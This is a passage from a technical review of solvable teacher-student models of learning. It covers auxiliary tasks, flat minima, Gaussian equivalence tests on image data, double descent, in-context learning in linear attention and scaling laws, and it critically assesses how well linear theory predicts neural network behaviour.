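Small overlap matrices are also useful for studying training methods. *An Analytical Theory of Auxiliary Learning* adds a second output to the network, with its own output weights and noisy labels, and trains the shared hidden units on both tasks in one pass. The main task has weight 1 in the training loss and the auxiliary task has weight β. Both sets of output weights are fixed at the teacher's values and have equal length, and ρ is the correlation between them. For linear units and small steps, the final error on the main task is

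E = E₀[1 − ρ²β(1 − β)/(1 + β)],

where E₀ is the error without the auxiliary task. Whatever the correlation, the best weight is β = √2 − 1, or about 0.41. It reduces the error by 17% if the two tasks are identical, and less if they are not. A weight above 1 makes the student worse than having no auxiliary task.

The benefit is small because the auxiliary task also makes the steps larger. Two identical tasks give two noisy labels for each input, and averaging these labels halves the error if both tasks have weight ½, which keeps the total step the same.

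Simulations with 784 inputs, averaged over 10 runs, confirmed the linear formula for four hidden units. Simulations of error-function networks with four hidden units (averaged over 5 runs) and ReLU networks with two (averaged over 10) agreed with a more general theory. In that theory, the best β is usually at most 0.41. The theory covers only students that end up close to the teacher. Some starting weights led the student elsewhere, but in some of these cases the auxiliary task helped it reach the teacher.

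### Flat minima

Many researchers expect a network to generalise better if its training loss is flat around the minimum, so that small changes in the weights hardly raise the loss. Annesi, Straziota and Malatesta (2026) tested this idea in *A Flatness-Generalization Relation in the Teacher-Student Tree-Committee Machine*, using a network in which each hidden unit receives a separate block of inputs. Student unit k can overlap only with teacher unit k, and all units are statistically equivalent, so the two overlap matrices reduce to two numbers, r and Q.

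Their activation function is erf(h), and they divide the sum over units by √K. Units with separate inputs are independent, so the products of different units average to zero. The error is therefore the same as for a single pair of units:

E = (2/π) { arcsin[2Q/(1 + 2Q)] + arcsin(2/3) − 2 arcsin[2r/√(3(1 + 2Q))] }.

The factors of 2 appear because erf(h) is steeper than erf(h/√2).

Annesi and colleagues used the replica method to find r, Q and the curvature of the loss in different directions at the trained student's weights. They asked whether the loss becomes flatter as more data reduces the test error. In regression, the average and the largest curvature fall with the error, but the smallest curvature does so only when there are more weights than examples.

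In classification, where the teacher outputs only a sign, all three measures follow the test error when there are many more weights than examples. With fewer weights than examples, the relation can reverse, and students with lower error are then in sharper minima. Results from gradient descent with 2,000 inputs and 20 hidden units, averaged over 20 seeds, agreed with the theory for both tasks. Even in this simple network, flatness is not a reliable sign of low test error unless one also knows the task, the amount of data and which curvature was measured.

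## What the linear model can and cannot say about neural networks

The formula for the test error came from expanding a square and averaging over new examples:

⟨(y − ŷ)²⟩ = ⟨y²⟩ − 2⟨yŷ⟩ + ⟨ŷ²⟩.

The expansion of the mean squared error into ⟨y²⟩, ⟨yŷ⟩ and ⟨ŷ²⟩ holds for a deep network as well as for a linear student, and anyone with held-out data can measure these three averages. If the teacher's output has variance 1, then ⟨yŷ⟩ is R and ⟨ŷ²⟩ is Q. This is true even when the held-out labels are noisy, because the noise is independent of ŷ.

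Suppose a network has ⟨y²⟩ = 1.25, ⟨yŷ⟩ = 0.90 and ⟨ŷ²⟩ = 3.15. Its error is then 2.60, and multiplying its outputs by 0.90/3.15, or 0.29, would lower the error to 0.99. So its outputs are much too large, but we can't tell from the identity why they are, or whether more data would help.

The linear theory predicts R and Q before any training takes place. For an unpenalised student with α = 0.9 and σ² = 0.25, it gives R = 0.90 and Q = 3.15. These predictions can fail, so we should test them on real data and real networks. They hold up well when the features are fixed and both training and testing use squared error. The evidence is much weaker for networks that learn their own features.

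### Ridge regression on real images

The best quantitative evidence comes from ridge regression on images, where the student's inputs are fixed functions of the pixels. Loureiro and colleagues treated real data as if they came from the Gaussian covariate model. Applying the theory requires the strength sᵢ of each feature direction and its share cᵢ of the variance of the labels. If vᵢ is the value of the features along direction i, then sᵢ is the average of vᵢ² and cᵢ is ⟨yvᵢ⟩²/sᵢ. The calculation doesn't require finding a teacher, because every linear teacher that fits all the labels gives the same averages.

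In one test, the student had to tell odd from even digits in MNIST, with labels of +1 and −1 and λ = 0.01. It received the raw pixels, 1,953 random features, or 1,953 outputs of a scattering transform, which is a fixed set of wavelet filters. In another test, it had to tell clothes worn above the waist from clothes worn below it in Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. The features came from a three-layer network with 2,352 units in each hidden layer. Loureiro and colleagues froze this network at several points between 0 and 200 epochs (passes through the data) of training, then refitted only the last layer on random subsets of the images.

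The errors, averaged over 10 subsets, closely followed the predicted curves, including the double descent peak. Loureiro and colleagues judge the fit from plots and give no numerical measure of it.

However, the theory used the labels of the whole data set, at least 60,000 images, to predict what a student would learn from a small part of it. The test error also covered the whole data set, including the images the student had trained on, which makes little difference only while the subset is small. The network that supplied the Fashion-MNIST features had already trained on every image and label. The experiment therefore tests whether means and covariances are enough to predict the error of a refitted last layer, not whether the theory can predict the features.

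### Starting from the pixels

In *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025) predicted learning curves without measuring the features. They studied kernel regression, which is ridge regression on a very large set of features defined implicitly by a formula called the kernel. Extremely wide networks behave like kernel regression if their weights are scaled suitably.

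The method starts from the covariance matrix of the pixels. Let γᵢ be the variance of the images along the i-th eigenvector of this matrix. Karkada and colleagues approximate each direction in feature space by a polynomial in these components, and take its strength to be

c_k × (the product of the γᵢ, one for each factor in the leading term),

where k is the degree of the polynomial and c_k depends on the kernel. Each polynomial then plays the role of one direction in the budget equation for inputs of unequal strength.

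For example, a Gaussian kernel of width 1 has c_k = c for every degree k. If two components have variances 0.1 and 0.001, the quadratic polynomial in the first has strength 0.01c and the linear polynomial in the second has strength 0.001c. The student therefore learns how the label curves along the first component before it learns the linear trend along the second.

Karkada and colleagues proved the approximation for Gaussian data in two limiting cases and found it was close for several real image datasets. They used it to predict learning curves on CIFAR-5m (a large collection of small images) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They also predicted how many ImageNet photographs the student needs to reduce the error on a given polynomial to 0.5. For tasks with real labels, they had to estimate from the data how much of the label each polynomial explains.

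The approximation gets worse as the data get simpler, from CIFAR to SVHN, MNIST and finally tabular data, because the components of simpler data sets are further from Gaussian.

They also trained three-layer networks that do learn features, using one polynomial at a time as the target. The networks learned the polynomials in the order predicted by the fixed-feature theory, but the training time was proportional to 1/√(strength), rather than 1/strength as it is for gradient descent on fixed features. A polynomial 10,000 times weaker than another would therefore take 10,000 times as long to learn with fixed features but only about 100 times as long in these networks.

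### When Gaussian equivalence fails

All these predictions rely on Gaussian equivalence, the claim that replacing the features with Gaussian variables of the same mean and covariance doesn't change the errors. For ridge regression with squared test error, the earlier results on non-Gaussian inputs make this plausible.

The claim can fail if we change only how we measure the error. Loureiro and colleagues trained students with squared loss to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones, then counted wrong answers instead of averaging squared errors. The weights were the same as in ridge regression, but the predicted classification error was wrong. The formula arccos(R/√Q)/π also requires the teacher and student outputs to be jointly Gaussian.

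For logistic regression, the theory worked well on images from a generative network with labels from another trained network. The generative network turns 100 Gaussian numbers into a picture resembling those in CIFAR-10. The theory failed on real greyscale CIFAR-10 images with their real labels. Both the images and the labels differ between the two cases, so we can't tell from this comparison which of them caused the failure.

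*When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (Wen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared two targets that have the same Gaussian equivalent. The inputs x were 50 Gaussian variables, which the student received through a layer of random weights and ReLUs, and the student was trained on 1,250 examples. One target was a polynomial in a single direction u·x, and the other was a polynomial with random coefficients spread over all the inputs. For the random polynomial, the Gaussian prediction was right with either squared or hinge loss for training and either squared or classification error for testing. For the single-direction target, it was right only when the training loss and the test error were both squared.

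A simplified version of their model shows why. Suppose the features are all the quadratic terms in x, and the target is (h² − 1)/√2 with h = u·x. After training, the student's output is close to

A(h² − 1)/√2 + Bz,

where z is an independent standard normal number, A measures how much of the target the student has learned, and B measures its other errors. The first term is not Gaussian, however large d is. With a random polynomial, the corresponding term is a sum of many small contributions and becomes Gaussian.

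The amount of data also matters. There are about d²/2 quadratic terms, so a student with a number of examples proportional to d can learn hardly any of them. Earlier work had established Gaussian equivalence for random features in that case. Wen and colleagues let the numbers of examples and features grow as d², which is enough to learn the quadratic part, and the non-Gaussian term then remains.

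| Data and student | Training loss | Test measure | Gaussian prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST odd or even digits, fixed features | squared | squared error | matches |
| The same students | squared | classification error | fails |
| Generated images, labels from a network | logistic | classification error | matches |
| Real CIFAR-10 images and labels | logistic | classification error | fails |
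| Random features, random polynomial | squared or hinge | squared or classification error | matches |
| Random features, single-direction polynomial | squared | squared error | matches |
| Random features, single-direction polynomial | squared | classification error | fails |
| Random features, single-direction polynomial | hinge | squared or classification error | fails |

Wen and colleagues correct the theory by keeping one non-Gaussian variable along the target and making everything else Gaussian. They prove that this gives the right training and test errors for a large class of targets.

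Yaakoubi and colleagues propose a similar repair for more general data. They split the student's weights into their average over training sets and a random deviation from it. The deviation contributes a Gaussian term to the output, so only the average weights can make the output non-Gaussian. For independent inputs of equal strength and a ridge penalty, the average student is Rw*, and the output is

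ŷ ≈ Ry* + √(Q − R²) z.

This is the formula given earlier for a Gaussian pair, except that y* has its true distribution. Yaakoubi and colleagues tested their general formula on MNIST, with the digits 3 and 6 in one class and 4 and 7 in the other. The student's outputs were clearly not Gaussian, and replacing the images with Gaussian data of the same mean and covariance gave the wrong performance. The corrected theory matched the distribution of outputs and the performance, but it relies on the same unproved principle as their ridge result.

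### Nonlinear networks trained from scratch

Advani and colleagues tested whether networks with a hidden layer overfit most where the linear theory would predict, when there is one adjustable weight per training example. They trained students of many sizes on 300 examples labelled by a teacher with 15 inputs and 30 ReLU units, with as much noise as signal in the labels, and averaged the results over 50 random seeds. They did not compute R and Q for these networks.

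When only the output weights were trained, overfitting peaked near 300 hidden units, as predicted. When both layers were trained, each hidden unit had 16 adjustable weights, so the peak should have occurred near 300/16, or about 19 units, and it did. This is a fairly strong result because the predicted location came from counting weights, not from fitting the curve.

In the linear model and in the student with fixed hidden units, the test error at the peak keeps growing as training continues. But when both layers were trained, it appeared to level off, although still far above the error at other sizes.

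With both layers trained and early stopping at the best time, the best student tested had 34,430 hidden units, more than 1,000 times as many as the teacher. But after very long training, the best size was about 5 units. A small ReLU network can't represent the teacher, so extra units can help in the same way extra inputs do in the linear models of Hastie and colleagues.

The same trends appeared when networks learned to tell 7s from 9s in 1,024 MNIST images. The peaks were less distinct, probably because training lasted only 5,000 epochs instead of the 75,000 or more in the other experiments.

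### The ResNet-18 comparison

Pezeshki and colleagues compared their two-speed linear model with ResNet-18, an 18-layer network for recognising images. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 1,000 epochs after giving 15% of the training images a wrong label, and averaged the results over 50 seeds. They plotted test error against training time for many strengths of weight decay.

With strong weight decay, the network learned without overfitting. With intermediate weight decay, the error fell and then rose, and with weak weight decay, it fell, rose and fell again. The linear model with condition number κ = 100 shows the same three patterns in the same order.

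The resemblance is only qualitative. Pezeshki and colleagues chose κ = 100 rather than measuring it in the network. They drew the linear results from their shortcut formulas, which are inaccurate partway through training. They also compared the network's share of wrong answers with the linear model's squared error.

That last difference matters because the linear model shows much weaker double descent when we measure it in the same way as the network. In the worked example of the two-speed model, with σ² = 0.25, the squared error falls to 0.55, rises to 0.78, falls to 0.39 and ends at 0.50. The overlaps at those four points give the fraction of outputs with the wrong sign, arccos(R/√Q)/π, which is about 0.27, 0.28, 0.19 and 0.20. The rise between the two descents almost disappears, because the rise in squared error comes mainly from an increase in the student's length, which doesn't affect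 the sign of its output.

The time scales of the linear model and the network don't match either. According to a caption in the paper, κ = 100 makes some features 100 times faster to learn, but under gradient descent the ratio of learning speeds is κ², or 10,000. If the network's first descent took at least one epoch, a second descent 10,000 times slower could not fit into 1,000 epochs. Pezeshki and colleagues trained the network with Adam, which may explain the difference, because Adam adjusts the step size of each weight separately and so reduces differences in speed.

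Wrong labels also differ from additive noise because they shrink the signal as well as adding noise to it. With ten classes and 15% wrong labels, the average label for an image is its correct label multiplied by 0.83, plus a constant.

### What the linear model leaves out

A linear student cannot change its inputs, whereas the network in the Fashion-MNIST experiment learned features that had full rank at first but spanned only 380 of 2,352 dimensions after 200 epochs. Given the features at each stage, the covariate model predicts the errors of a refitted last layer, but it can't predict that the features will lose rank. Learning features also doesn't always help immediately. On the generated images, Loureiro and colleagues found that the network's random initial features gave better results than its features from early in training.

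Depth changes the course of training even if every layer is linear. Consider one direction with eigenvalue a and teacher weight 1. A linear student with weight w follows dw/dt = a(1 − w), so it learns fastest at the start. A two-layer linear student has the weight p = uz, where u and z belong to different layers. If u and z start out equal, gradient descent gives

dp/dt = 2ap(1 − p).

Learning is now slow when p is small. The student takes a time of 2.3/a to reach p = 0.5 from p = 0.01, and 4.6/a from p = 0.0001. The linear student takes 0.69/a from zero. Under gradient descent with small steps, the training error of a linear student is a sum of decaying exponentials, so it falls more and more slowly. It cannot stay flat for a long time and then drop suddenly, as the training error of a deep network can. Advani and colleagues note that earlier work on deep linear networks with several outputs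 found multiple drops of this kind.

A linear student also misses any structure that does not appear in the correlations between inputs and labels. Suppose each input is +1 or −1 with equal probability (before scaling), and the correct label is the product of the first two. The label is then uncorrelated with every input, so on average R is zero and the test error is 1 + Q. The student can do no better than always outputting zero, however many examples it has. A network with a few hidden units can represent this rule exactly.

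Real data do not come with a known teacher. Loureiro and colleagues used kernel regression to tell 8s from 9s in a collection of 7,000 images. Their theory assumes a linear teacher that fits all the labels, so it predicts that the error will vanish as the training set approaches the size of the collection, but the actual error levelled off above zero. A teacher built from a finite data set also fits that set's accidental patterns, which new images may not share.

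### The argument over solvable models

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, defend simple models by analogy with physics. Physicists learn a great deal from the harmonic oscillator, the hydrogen atom and the Ising model of a magnet, although few real systems are so simple. Simon and colleagues expect solvable cases to do the same for a "mechanics" of learning, which would predict coarse averages instead of individual weights. They want predictions that experiments can refute, and clear limits on where each result applies. They also admit that training methods are still found largely by trial and error, and that theory plays little role in daily practice.

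The comparison with physics works best where there is reason to think the missing details don't matter. The Ising model describes real magnets near their critical temperature because many details of the material stop mattering there. Ridge regression on fixed features has a similar justification, since only the means and covariances of the data matter. There is no comparable result for ResNet-18. Karkada and colleagues, who also work on solvable models, call the need to handle real data "the elephant in the room" of much of this theory.

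A solvable model can still show that a cause is sufficient. In the two-speed model, unequal learning speeds produce double descent over training time without hidden layers, nonlinear units or label noise, so none of these is necessary for it. This result holds whether or not the model resembles ResNet-18. But it does not settle whether unequal learning speeds cause the second descent in that network, because several other models produce a similar curve for different reasons.

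One could test whether a network's second descent has the same cause as the two-speed model's, or only resembles it, by changing the supposed cause and checking whether the effect changes by the predicted amount. In the two-speed model, multiplying the step size of the slow weights by 4 should make the second descent happen in a quarter of the time, without changing when the first happens. To test this in a network, one would first have to identify its slow directions and measure their speed, then predict the time of the second descent before continuing the training.

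Removing the wrong labels would help to separate rival explanations. The two-speed model still predicts a rise and a second fall in test error with clean labels, while Stephenson and Lee's model predicts them only with label noise. If ResNet-18's second descent disappeared with clean labels, that would be evidence against the two-speed explanation, at least as the main cause.

Pezeshki and colleagues report that Heckel and Yilmaz's remedy of separate step sizes can also remove the second descent in a network whose layers learn at different times. This is the closest existing test, and it supports the idea that unequal learning speeds matter. But it does not confirm that fast and slow *input features* are responsible, because it concerns the speeds of different layers and the linear model has only one layer.

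### In-context learning

A language model can often pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. This is called in-context learning, and R and Q describe a simple version of it well. Suppose the prompt contains L examples of a linear task with d inputs of variance 1/d. A single layer of linear attention can then answer a new question x with ŷ = w·x, where

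w = c(d/L) Σ yx,

the sum runs over the examples in the prompt, and c is a number that the model learned in pretraining. (In general, c is a matrix. With unlimited pretraining on tasks that favour no direction, the matrix is a multiple of the identity.)

The model therefore acts as a linear student that takes one step of gradient descent. On average w is cw*, so R = c. Each example also adds a nearly random vector, which contributes to the squared length. With α_c = L/d, the result is

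Q = c²[1 + (1 + σ²)/α_c].

Choosing c to minimise 1 + Q − 2R gives

E = (1 + σ²)/(α_c + 1 + σ²).

Without noise, the error of a single linear attention layer is 0.5 when the number of examples in the prompt, L, equals the number of inputs, d. It falls to 0.33 at L = 2d and 0.09 at L = 10d. Least squares fitted to the same examples would have no error once L ≥ d, so the attention layer uses its examples less efficiently than least squares does.

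The calculation also predicts that a model pretrained on short prompts will have a higher error on longer prompts than a model pretrained at the longer length. A model pretrained on noise-free prompts with α_c = 1 has c = 0.5, and its error on prompts with a different α_c is (1 − c)² + c²/α_c. With ten times as many examples as inputs, this is 0.275, three times the error of a model pretrained on prompts of that length. Even with unlimited examples, the error only falls to 0.25, because the model still shrinks its answers by half.

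*In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* extends the theory to nonlinear tasks, in which each label is a fixed nonlinear function of one weighted sum, and the weights change from task to task. It compares a kernel learner, which applies fixed nonlinear functions to the inputs before attention, with a feature learner, which applies attention to the raw inputs and then a learned nonlinear function to the result. For the kernel learner, the replica method gives an error of

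ν_out + ν_in(1 − 2m + q) + q̄/α_c,

where α_c is now the number of examples divided by the number of features. The fixed features can represent a share ν_in of the labels' variance but not the remaining share ν_out. The numbers m and q play the roles of R and Q, and the last term is the noise from having a finite prompt. In the linear example above, m = c and q = q̄ = c².

To learn the degree-k part of the nonlinear function, the kernel learner needs on the order of dᵏ examples in its prompt. When d = 100, there are 100 features of degree one, 5,049 of degree two and 171,600 of degree three, and learning each degree takes a comparable number of examples. The feature learner needs only on the order of d examples for all degrees together. It uses the linear part of the function to find the right direction, and its learned function then supplies the rest, so it fails if the function has no linear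 part.

The kernel learner can have a lower error than the feature learner on tasks from pretraining if there were few of them and plenty of data. The predictions closely matched simulations over a wide range of settings, although the theory assumes Gaussian equivalence without proving it. The tasks were synthetic, and the models had one attention layer, with the nonlinear function trained in a separate stage. So the results explain how such a layer can learn in context, but do not show that large language models work in the same way.

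### Scaling laws

The error of many neural networks falls roughly as a power of the amount of data or computation. Simon and colleagues compare these scaling laws to the laws of Kepler and Boyle, which were useful before anyone could derive them. They list predicting the scaling laws as an open problem.

The linear model does produce power laws, if we put power laws into it. Let the strength of direction i fall as i^(−a), with a greater than 1, and its share of the teacher's signal as i^(−b). There are many more directions than examples, no label noise and no penalty. The student then learns a number of directions proportional to n, and the signal in the remaining ones gives

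E ∝ n^(−(b − 1)),

provided that b − 1 is less than 2a. If b = 1.5, four times as much data halves the error. If b = 1.1, halving it takes about 1,000 times as much. The step-size schedules of Bordelon and Mori and the weak-to-strong results of Wu and colleagues start from similar assumptions.

The linear model also shows that when we fit a power law plus a constant to a scaling curve, the constant can exceed the noise in the data, although people often interpret it as that noise. In the earlier example with a = 2 and no penalty, the constant is 2σ² for error measured on noisy labels. Noise in the new labels contributes only σ², and a well-chosen penalty would remove the rest.

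This derivation replaces one unexplained power law with two others. That is progress for kernel regression, because Karkada and colleagues can estimate the strengths and shares from the data. But when a network learns its own features, the strengths change during training, so measuring them at the start is not enough.

Karkada and colleagues' experiment with three-layer networks suggests how large the effect could be. With fixed features, gradient descent on plentiful data learns about t^(1/a) directions in time t, and the error falls as t^(−(b − 1)/a). If the training time for each direction is instead proportional to 1/√(strength), the number of directions grows as t^(2/a), which doubles the exponent of the error. They trained on one polynomial at a time, so the rule is still untested for networks that learn many at once.
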